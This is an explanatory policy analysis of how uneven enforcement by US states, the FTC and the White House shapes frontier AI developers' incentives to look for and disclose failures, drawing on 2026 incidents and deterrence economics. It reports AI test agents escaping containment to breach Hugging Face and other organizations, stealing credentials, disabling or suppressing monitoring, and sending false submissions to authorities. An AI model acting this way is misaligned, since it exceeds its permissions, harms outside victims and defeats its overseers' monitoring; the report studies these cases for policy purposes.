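# How uneven enforcement across frontier AI developers changes incentives to invest in safety

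## What uneven enforcement is and which rules bind frontier developers

Enforcement is uneven when officials treat companies differently for similar conduct, whatever the cause. In AI policy, the concern is frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their systems sometimes fail in ways that matter for public safety. For example, a model may enter a computer system without permission during testing, or a thief may copy the files that make up a model. People outside the companies hear about only some of these failures.

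Suppose two developers have the same failures. One pays people to look for them and publishes what they find. The other does not look, or looks and keeps quiet. An attorney general reads the published account and sues the first developer, but nobody sues the second because its failures are unknown. If enforcement works this way, every company watching has a reason to look less and publish less. Some people think this is a serious flaw in how authorities now treat AI companies. Others answer that enforcement has always meant acting on known failures, and still others blame laws that let companies decide whether to disclose.

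A visible failure is one that people outside the company know about, whether they learned of it from the company itself, a victim, a tester, a journalist or an employee. For instance, KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that in July 2026 the model-hosting platform Hugging Face caught an intruder in its servers days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing. A self-report is a narrower case in which the developer discloses its own failure, to an authority or to the public, before others have revealed it.

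### Four causes of unequal treatment

Similar developers can meet different treatment for at least four reasons, and complaints about unfair enforcement tend to run them together.

The plainest cause of uneven enforcement is that authorities see more of a company that publishes more. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what they make public. It listed regular reports from Anthropic and OpenAI on how people misuse their models. It found no such reports from Meta about frontier models, and little from xAI beyond a stated aim of being transparent about risk policy. The comparison doesn't show whether Meta and xAI had more or fewer cases of misuse, but a prosecutor working from the public record would find more to ask about at Anthropic and OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena (2026) predict in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is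 Not Mandatory* that while reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will draw more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. They give no data for this prediction.

The severity of harm depends on luck as much as on conduct. Two developers may run the same risky test behind the same weak barriers, and one model does no damage while the other disables a hospital's records. An authority that pursues only the hospital case treats the same conduct differently, but it does so because of the damage, which the developer could not have undone by publishing less.

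Legal exposure also differs between companies, depending on where they operate, how big they are and what they have promised. According to the Future of Life Institute, rules from 2023 require Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to report unlawful AI-generated content to the authorities, and the United States has no equivalent rules. American state laws fine only companies above a revenue threshold. A company that breaks its published safety plan can be in breach of the law where a company with a vaguer plan would not be. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California law by departing from its own plan when it released a new coding model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires little: "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it."

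Finally, political or discretionary choices can make enforcement uneven. Prosecutors have limited staff and their own priorities. In California, New York and Illinois, the attorney general, an elected official, alone decides whether to sue over an unreported AI incident. Private citizens cannot bring the case instead, and a decision not to sue usually leaves no public record.

Of the four causes, only unequal visibility is the transparency problem, because it is the only one a developer can escape by looking less hard for its failures or saying less about them. Legal exposure through promises comes close, but it discourages commitments, because a company can protect itself by promising little and still publish every failure. In practice, the causes are hard to tell apart. A lawsuit against a candid developer with a bad incident, a detailed safety plan and an ambitious attorney general in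 its home state could reflect all four. To isolate visibility, an observer would have to compare that lawsuit with an equally bad failure that another developer kept hidden, and hidden failures are missing from the record.

### What a developer weighs

Enforcement deters failures by penalizing them, and three quantities describe the penalty a developer faces. The detection probability, *p*, is the chance that an authority discovers and punishes a failure that the developer does not report. The full sanction, *F*, is the penalty for a failure that the authority discovers without the developer's help. The reduced sanction, *R*, is the penalty for a failure that the developer reports itself. Despite its name, *R* is not guaranteed to be smaller than *F*, and it may not be where the law makes no provision for self-reports.

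In the basic model of deterrence, a firm compares the cost of taking care with the expected penalty, p × F, where p is the chance of being caught and F is the fine. If p is one in five and F is $10 million, each unreported failure carries an expected penalty of $2 million. On penalties alone, a safeguard certain to stop one such failure is worth buying at any price below $2 million. An authority can strengthen the incentive by raising fines or catching more failures, and doubling either p or F doubles the expected penalty.

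That calculation treats safety spending as a single thing, but prevention and internal detection need to be considered separately. Prevention makes failures rarer, for example through better-sealed test environments. Internal detection finds failures through monitoring, log review and evaluations. A larger p × F gives a developer a reason to spend more on prevention, but it could either raise or lower spending on internal detection. A developer that finds a failure early can repair it before anyone gets hurt, and can choose to report it. Reporting costs less in penalties than silence only when R is below p × F (with the figures above, below $2 million, a discount of more than 80 percent on F). But compared with never looking, finding a failure can also raise p, because it leaves records that an investigator can demand and employees who know about the failure and may talk.

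### The laws that require reports

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, and a bill proposed in Congress would displace those laws. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

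New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, follows the same design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amending text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, places a supervising office inside the Department of Financial Services and gives that office the power to write rules. In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028.

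The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations for models deployed in the EU, a tenth of the American figure, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide by the evaluation nonprofit METR for laboratory staff. A Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its safety chapter, but Meta declined to sign and must show compliance by other means.

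| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours from determining, or having facts for a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
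| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | 72 hours from having facts for a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Code in use since August 2025; enforcement scheduled from August 2026 | 2 days (critical infrastructure), 5 (serious cybersecurity breach), 10 (a death), 15 (other serious harm) | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

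All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then report the incident to an appropriate authority for that danger, such as the police.

Under the three state acts, a large developer can owe a fine for failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false statement about its risks or its framework, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. Illinois also fines developers for skipping the audit. None of the acts imposes a fine for the incident itself, so a developer whose model caused a disaster would owe nothing under them if it had followed its framework, told the truth and reported on time. In these statutes F is mostly a penalty for failing to disclose, and it is small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company right at the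 revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers. A frontier developer below the threshold has the same duty to report an incident but faces no fine under these acts for ignoring it. The European cap on fines rises with a company's turnover, reaching €300 million on turnover of €10 billion.

The European rules also require more information. The states ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A signatory of the Code must provide an analysis of the root cause, updates at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. It must also monitor outside sources such as press reports and incident databases, which comes close to a duty to look for incidents, and give users and third parties a way to report them. The Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen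 quote, warn companies outside the Code to expect more requests for information, because the EU's AI Office will understand less about how they comply.

### Older law that applies to everyone

The state acts leave earlier law in force. A clause in SB 53 makes its duties cumulative with those under other law, and the New York and Illinois acts contain the same clause. Three older legal tools matter most. State consumer-protection statutes forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces the same prohibition at the federal level under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Public nuisance, a much older doctrine, prohibits unreasonable interference with rights the public holds in common, such as health and safety. States used it against opioid makers, with mixed results in court.

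These tools have no computing threshold, revenue threshold or list of reportable events. An attorney general can apply them to whatever comes to light, so they matter a great deal for visible failures. The penalties can also exceed the new caps. California's unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have counted violations by the number of consumers affected, so penalties for a practice affecting a million people could in principle far exceed the $1 million that SB 53 allows. The Federal Trade Commission has less power to impose such penalties because it can usually seek them only when a company has broken a rule or an earlier order.

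Cases under older laws also rely on what companies write down. A deception case requires a statement to compare with the company's conduct, and a developer with forty pages of published safety commitments has made many more such statements than a developer with two. Negligence and nuisance cases often depend on what the company knew, and the best evidence of that tends to be in its own monitoring records.

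A developer that files an incident report therefore cannot treat the matter as closed. All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests, which keeps them from newspapers and competitors but not from prosecutors. In Illinois the report goes to the attorney general. New York's office must consider passing reports on to the attorney general, and California's may send them to other state agencies and the federal government. None of the three acts contains a self-report credit, meaning a reduction or waiver of the penalty for a developer that reports, cooperates and fixes the problem, so R depends on how an attorney general using older law decides to treat the disclosure.

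### What counts as a critical safety incident

The duty to report in all three states covers only a "critical safety incident", and the three reporting laws define the term in the same words. It has four branches:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned), and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident;
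- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

As Arnold and Llerena point out, every part of the definition except the one on deception requires actual harm. If spies copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would therefore owe no incident report unless someone died or was injured as a result. The definition would also exclude an incident in which a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of a company's data, as long as it hurt nobody and deceived nobody at its developer. A fall in a company's share price never counts as property damage.

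An incident that hurt no one is therefore reportable only under the branch on deception, and only if it meets all of that branch's conditions. Arnold and Llerena applied those conditions to the Hugging Face intrusion. The models may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to finish a task; public accounts do not establish whether they tried to hide what they were doing. The exclusion for evaluations probably does not apply, since OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill inside a sealed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is materially increased catastrophic risk, because the intrusion injured nobody and cost little money. At a California state hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report,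 according to the news site Mission Local. If models breaking into another company's servers on their own initiative does not meet the threshold, few incidents without casualties will.

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the definition makes reporting depend on facts that often only an investigation can establish, such as whether a model deceived anyone or whether an incident points to greater danger. The report is supposed to start that investigation. A narrow definition does spare small state offices large numbers of trivial filings, and it makes clear what companies must report to avoid a fine. But a filing that consists of a date, some reasons and a short statement takes little work, and Arnold and Llerena argue that a much wider range of incidents could trigger it, with the present categories kept for more demanding disclosures.

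The developer also judges, in the first instance, whether its own incident meets the definition, and if it decides that the incident does not, the state receives nothing to check. The reporting deadlines depend on what the developer knows. California's 15 days run from discovery, and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois run from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a developer that never examines its logs may never trigger the deadline. The acts require a large developer's framework to cover how it identifies incidents, and the developer must follow that framework, but it also writes it. The summaries of internal risk have the same weakness, because SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" the developer makes. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and no rule sets a minimum standard for one, a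 company has an incentive to assess less rigorously or not at all.

European law may have a similar gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* applied the Act's definition of a "serious incident" to the Hugging Face case. The only part of that definition that might fit was serious harm to property, and "property" there appears to mean physical objects. The Commission has recognized the mismatch, and its guidelines contain a workaround for cybersecurity incidents.

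Some of this could change without new legislation. New York's office may consider additional reporting requirements if it decides they would serve safety and transparency. California has less room to make such changes. Each year from 2027, its Department of Technology must review who counts as a frontier developer and which models count as frontier models, but the statute doesn't require it to review what counts as a critical safety incident. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues on putting SB 53 into practice, lists fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to secure.

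For now, a US frontier developer that discovers a failure with no casualties can usually decide whether to disclose it. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that has already had to explain itself publicly has little to lose from a rule that would require its competitors to do the same.

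## What developers disclosed in 2026 and whom authorities pursued

OpenAI had to explain its role in a breach of Hugging Face's servers because Hugging Face went public first. Hugging Face reported the breach on July 16, 2026. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own experimental models had carried out the attack after getting out of a test environment that should have been sealed. The company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

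The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit in November. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The breach was already public when OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers, so its announcement was only partly a self-report.

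### What developers disclosed after the Hugging Face attack

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own hacking tests. By the next day, it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organizations. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of those runs ended in a break-in, four of them at the same organization. Irregular, an outside evaluation company, supplied the test environment, which had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

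In the most serious incident, the models took login credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of an organization's real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers before the hosting site removed it. Anthropic notified the three organizations on July 27. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

The detection probability, *p*, seems to have depended largely on Anthropic's decision to search. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and for about three months neither Anthropic nor, as far as anyone knows, the victims were aware of it. If Anthropic had not searched, the public would probably never have heard of these cases, and no authority could have asked about them.

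In August, while assembling transcripts for the evaluation nonprofit METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its first scan had skipped. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case, in which a Claude model had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic posted on August 31, discusses the institute's case and Anthropic's own three July incidents, and is unusually frank about the company's monitoring. Anthropic wrote that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense where it needed several. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for the most part it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A plaintiff suing Anthropic for negligence could cite these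 statements prominently in a complaint.

Meta and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, followed with their own disclosures in August. In September, news organizations reported more targets of OpenAI's models, including the University of New Mexico's digital library and an Australian government health database. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

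Anthropic's next disclosure came on October 8, when it told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. An official said the department had processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. On October 9 Anthropic published a report confirming several incidents, including one in which a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

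As before, Anthropic had discovered these incidents itself, in late September, but months after some of them happened. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". So a company can find and report its own failure and still be criticized for being slow.

### How authorities responded

In August, 15 attorneys general took the states' first joint action by writing to OpenAI, arguing that the company may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident, protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe. One of the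 signatories, Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena on August 24 in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

By the time of the letter, Anthropic's account of its three break-ins was already public. The attorneys general still addressed their demands to OpenAI.

In 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments, such as an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico. The agreement is an example of unequal legal exposure because it gave California a reason to scrutinize OpenAI that was unrelated to how much the company published about its failures.

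California Attorney General Bonta had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident by early September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month. According to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his office was also continuing to monitor the wider AI industry's compliance with state law. The 15 attorneys general who signed the August letter are all Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat, so party politics is a poor explanation for the focus on OpenAI.

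The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, responded the day Anthropic published its October report. It described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and told Anthropic to be fully transparent with those affected and to help repair any harm. It also said that every company must disclose incidents involving its models immediately and remedy the damage. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said in the statement, which Curi and colleagues published in full.

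*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the directive as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. It is hard to see how officials would enforce it. The statement doesn't define an incident, sets no deadline beyond "immediately" and names no penalty. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading American developers but cites no statute. The immediate consequence for Anthropic was a public rebuke. Its competitors were not rebuked but received the same instruction to report, so they too would now be defying the White House if they didn't report an incident.

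The Federal Trade Commission went further on October 14, when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas an agency uses to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. Citing a person familiar with the investigation, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to compel top executives to testify. The request for both incident records and marketing materials suggests that the agency is comparing what the companies told customers with what they knew. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the agency, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

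It is unclear whether any other developer has received such a demand. Curi's source said that demands to "third party AI organizations" would come later, which could mean other developers or outside testers like Irregular. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), an FTC spokesperson had told CBS News that the investigation covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The spokesperson confirmed this by October 5, several days before Anthropic told the government about the visa applications, so that disclosure cannot have started the investigation, although it may have influenced what the FTC asked for.

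A private lawsuit took a different approach to choosing its targets. On November 12 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, together. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* rests on the same California statute that Bonta would use four days later, but seeks only a court order. (Private plaintiffs under that statute cannot collect civil penalties and must show that they lost money or property.)

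The nonprofits begin with a list of incidents, all involving OpenAI or Anthropic. They connect the other three defendants to the danger by quoting general statements about AI: Elon Musk of SpaceX on "civilization destruction", Mark Zuckerberg of Meta on the need to keep control of superintelligence, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Plaintiffs can therefore sue a developer with no known incident of its own by arguing that the whole industry's product is dangerous. They still build the case from candid statements, but these are warnings about the future that leaders at all five companies have made, so a developer gains little protection from this kind of suit by hiding its incidents.

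### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees, in San Francisco Superior Court. No other developer is a defendant.

The suit has two legal bases, both much older than the state's AI laws. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, when it had removed safeguards for testing, broken its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that it could not contain its models. Under public nuisance law, he argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer, and that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself.

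The complaint's caption does not list SB 53, which fits the state emergency office's view that the Hugging Face incident fell below that law's reporting threshold. The most important American enforcement action so far over a frontier model's behavior therefore relies on statutes that were not written for AI.

Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue. The state also seeks restitution for people and organizations that lost money, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, as Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but the total could be far larger if the court counted affected customers instead. An order changing OpenAI's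 operations may matter more than the penalties, because it could restrict how the company tests its models while competitors carry on as before.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, only some of which it had described in public. According to the complaint, OpenAI then refused to provide details of all the incidents and answered the state's subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders describing selected incidents. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative and says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to do so.

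Bonta also uses OpenAI's safety publications against it. Boone reports that the suit cites the October disclosure about agents disabling their monitoring and a November research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Neither publication was about Hugging Face, but Bonta uses both to support the claim that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company said that since July it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further cases.

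This reply is partly persuasive, because the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot suggest that models misbehave during testing at more than one company. But Bonta's allegations also concern how OpenAI ran its tests, what it told the public about them and how it treated investigators, and another developer's record on those points could be better or worse. OpenAI's complaint is also narrower than the worry about transparency, since a company can be unfairly singled out for its size, fame or promises even if it never disclosed anything voluntarily.

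There appears to have been no ruling in the case by early December, and no California suit against a second developer. The table shows where each company stood at that point, excluding the nonprofits' suit, which names every company listed except Moonshot.

| Developer | What it disclosed in 2026 | Who found it first | Known harm to outsiders | Known official action over the incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
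| OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack (July); agents disabling internal monitoring (October); more than 80 losses of control, admitted to California | Hugging Face found the July attack; OpenAI and third parties found later cases | Days-long breach at Hugging Face; access to other organizations' systems, including a foreign government's health database | Letter from 15 states; subpoenas from Alabama and California; FTC demand; California suit |
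| Anthropic | Three break-ins (July) and a fourth found in August; visa applications, a false police tip and other actions (October) | Mostly Anthropic; the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case | Stolen credentials and access to real data at outside organizations; false submissions to government bodies | White House rebuke; FTC demand |
| Meta | A disclosure in August | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
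| Moonshot | A disclosure in August | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| Google | Unclear whether it has disclosed any incident | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Unclear whether it has disclosed any incident | Unclear | Unclear | None known |

### Did authorities punish candor?

The 15 attorneys general and Bonta all pursued OpenAI, and none of them is known to have taken formal action against Anthropic. Anthropic searched for failures that no victim had noticed and published them within a week, while OpenAI's main failure became known through its victim. The states' behavior therefore contradicts the simplest form of the claim that authorities punish candor, which predicts that the developer that volunteers the most will suffer the most.

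The evidence does not show that Anthropic earned leniency by reporting itself, because OpenAI's case was worse in several other ways. It involved hundreds of agents acting together over days, while Anthropic's July report concerned six separate test runs. Bonta also had a binding agreement with OpenAI, and he alleges misleading assurances and obstruction. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, and by the time Bonta filed, at least eight states were suing it over alleged harm to ChatGPT users. Any of these differences could explain why California sued OpenAI and not Anthropic. The attorney general's office has not publicly credited Anthropic for its disclosure, so other developers cannot tell whether the reduced sanction, *R*, is lower than the full sanction, *F*, or whether Anthropic's incidents were less serious.

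The federal record gives less reason to think that developers can disclose incidents safely. The two companies known to have received FTC demands have the longest public lists of incidents, and one of them found most of its incidents itself. Google and SpaceX also train frontier models, but neither is known to have received a demand. This pattern could have arisen because the FTC started from the public record or because Google and SpaceX contained their models better.

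A developer's silence does little to settle which explanation is right, because failures of this kind are rare and hard to spot. Anthropic found about one bad run in every 23,500 it reviewed in July. If such runs were scattered at random, someone who read 1,000 transcripts would have about a 4 percent chance of finding at least one. A developer could run tens of thousands of tests, check a sample and honestly report that it had found nothing. Outsiders could not distinguish it from a developer with perfect containment, or from one that had found several break-ins and kept quiet.

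Meta made a disclosure in August and is not known to have received an FTC demand, which is slight evidence against a simple rule that disclosure leads to a subpoena. But the agency may still send more demands. If it also questions Google, Meta and SpaceX about their testing, the October demands will look like the first stage of an industry-wide inquiry, and the case that it targeted companies that disclosed will be much weaker.

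The California suit offers better evidence for a more modest claim, that a company's candor can be used against it even when it didn't prompt the lawsuit. Hugging Face's report would have drawn attention to OpenAI regardless of what OpenAI published afterwards. But once Bonta was preparing a case, OpenAI's voluntary reports about its monitoring became useful to the state. In October and November, OpenAI published some of the evidence that Bonta now uses to call its years of reassuring statements misleading. A company lawyer who read the complaint could reasonably advise making fewer promises, publishing fewer failures, or both.

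The same complaint also makes it risky for a developer not to monitor its models. Bonta alleges that for weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, and he treats the company's late discovery as evidence of poor monitoring. If a court agrees, developers will not be able to defend themselves by saying they didn't know. Every frontier developer would then have a reason to spend more on internal detection, but only for failures that someone else is likely to notice. Hugging Face caught its intruder within days, but the two organizations that Anthropic reached in July had no idea that a model had been in their systems. A developer that never searched its transcripts for such incidents would so far have had little to fear from any attorney general.

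## The case that punishing visible failures discourages transparency

The fear that authorities punish companies for examining themselves is older than AI. The Coors Brewing Company did a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the emissions, and the state health department sought more than $1 million in fines. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) points out that the department would never have known about the emissions if Coors had not investigated.

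Another brewer could conclude that it should keep the results of its reviews to itself, or that it should stop reviewing its operations. Economists and legal scholars modeled both choices in the 1990s, and their models give the best support for the claim that punishing visible failures makes companies less transparent. The models aren't about AI, but they assume only that a firm can learn things about its own failures that an authority would struggle to find out. That assumption fits an AI company that runs tens of thousands of tests on its own servers.

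### Reporting a known failure

A company that has found a failure and cares only about penalties reports it only when the penalty for reporting is no larger than the expected penalty for silence:

R ≤ p × F.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, built a theory of enforcement on this condition. In their model, each person would gain something from a harmful act, some more than others, and an authority inspects a fraction p of the population. Without self-reporting, people commit the act when their gain is at least p × F. If the authority offers the sanction R to anyone who confesses, offenders choose the smaller of R and p × F, so people commit the act when their gain is at least that amount. Setting R equal to p × F leaves this threshold unchanged. The same people commit the act, so deterrence is the same, but now they all confess and the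 authority can stop inspecting them.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 factories pollute illegally, and a regulator inspects 10 percent of factories at $10,000 a visit. Without self-reporting, it makes 100 visits and spends $1 million. With R set at p × F, the 200 polluters report themselves, and the regulator inspects 10 percent of the other 800 for $800,000, saving $200,000. It can't stop inspecting, because p would then be zero and polluters would have no reason to report themselves.

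Arun Malik independently reached a similar result in a 1993 article on pollution control. In *Self-reporting and Market Structure* (2021), Rablen and Samuel credit both papers with showing that self-reporting can achieve a given level of compliance at a lower cost. The discount only needs to bring the fine slightly below what an offender expects to pay by keeping quiet. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell's *Public Enforcement of Law* (1998), the fine is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 10 percent, so an offender who keeps quiet expects to pay $100. A $99 fine for confessing is enough to bring people forward and barely weakens deterrence.

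Penalizing self-reports therefore doesn't always discourage them. It does when p is low and R is close to F, as may be the case in the American states, where no frontier AI law offers a credit for self-reporting. Kaplow and Shavell thought this was common in other fields too. They wrote that incentives to report "frequently seem weak" because the discount is often modest even where the chance of punishment is well below one, though they gave no figures. If p is 10 percent, a company offered half off the fine can still expect to pay five times as much by reporting as by saying nothing.

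Livernois and McKenna's *Truth or Consequences?* (1996) adds a self-reporting requirement and enforcement power to the standard model of pollution control, and finds that under plausible conditions *lower* fines for noncompliance produce *higher* compliance. A lower fine makes it cheaper for a firm to report honestly, and the regulator can use honest reports to decide where to use its enforcement power. In the basic model of deterrence, by contrast, a higher fine always increases compliance.

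Companies may also stay silent because they misjudge the odds. Polinsky and Shavell note that behavior depends on perceived rather than actual penalties and probabilities. Frontier developers have only a few cases from which to estimate R, so one well-publicized lawsuit that quotes a company's own disclosures could change what every developer expects to lose by reporting.

### Choosing not to look

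In Kaplow and Shavell's model, offenders know what they did, but a frontier developer often doesn't know what its models have done unless it searches its records, and it can choose not to.

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, analyzed whether companies that are liable for their employees' crimes will monitor those employees. Monitoring lowers a company's expected penalty by deterring some crimes, but raises it by making the authorities more likely to learn about the crimes that still happen. When the second effect is larger, a company that is liable whatever precautions it took will not monitor at all.

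*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives an example in which monitoring employees reduces crime but raises the company's expected penalties. The company pays a penalty, F, for each detected offense. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities detect each offense with a probability of one in five, so the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F, or F. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the probability of detection rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × F, or 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring. The company therefore does better by not monitoring, however large F is. Raising F widens the gap, because monitoring adds $5 million to the expected penalties when F is $10 million and $50 million when F is $100 million.

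Monitoring can pay for itself only if it reduces offenses by a larger factor than it raises the chance of detection. It does so in a second version of the example, where offenses fall from five to two and the probability of detection rises from one in five to one in three, so expected penalties fall from F to two-thirds of F. A large enough fine will now persuade the company to monitor, but the company still undervalues it. Arlen and Kraakman set F at three times the harm from an offense, the usual formula when the authorities catch one offense in three. Monitoring then saves the company an amount equal to the harm from one offense, while it spares the public the harm from three.

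A company that looks for wrongdoing in its own operations raises the chance of detection even if it keeps its findings to itself, because the search leaves behind records and employees who know about the wrongdoing. Arlen and Kraakman add that a company cannot withhold its records by claiming a right against self-incrimination, and that employees can be paid under some laws for reporting wrongdoing. They give an example in which the US government used a securities firm's own trading records and taped telephone calls to build a case against it.

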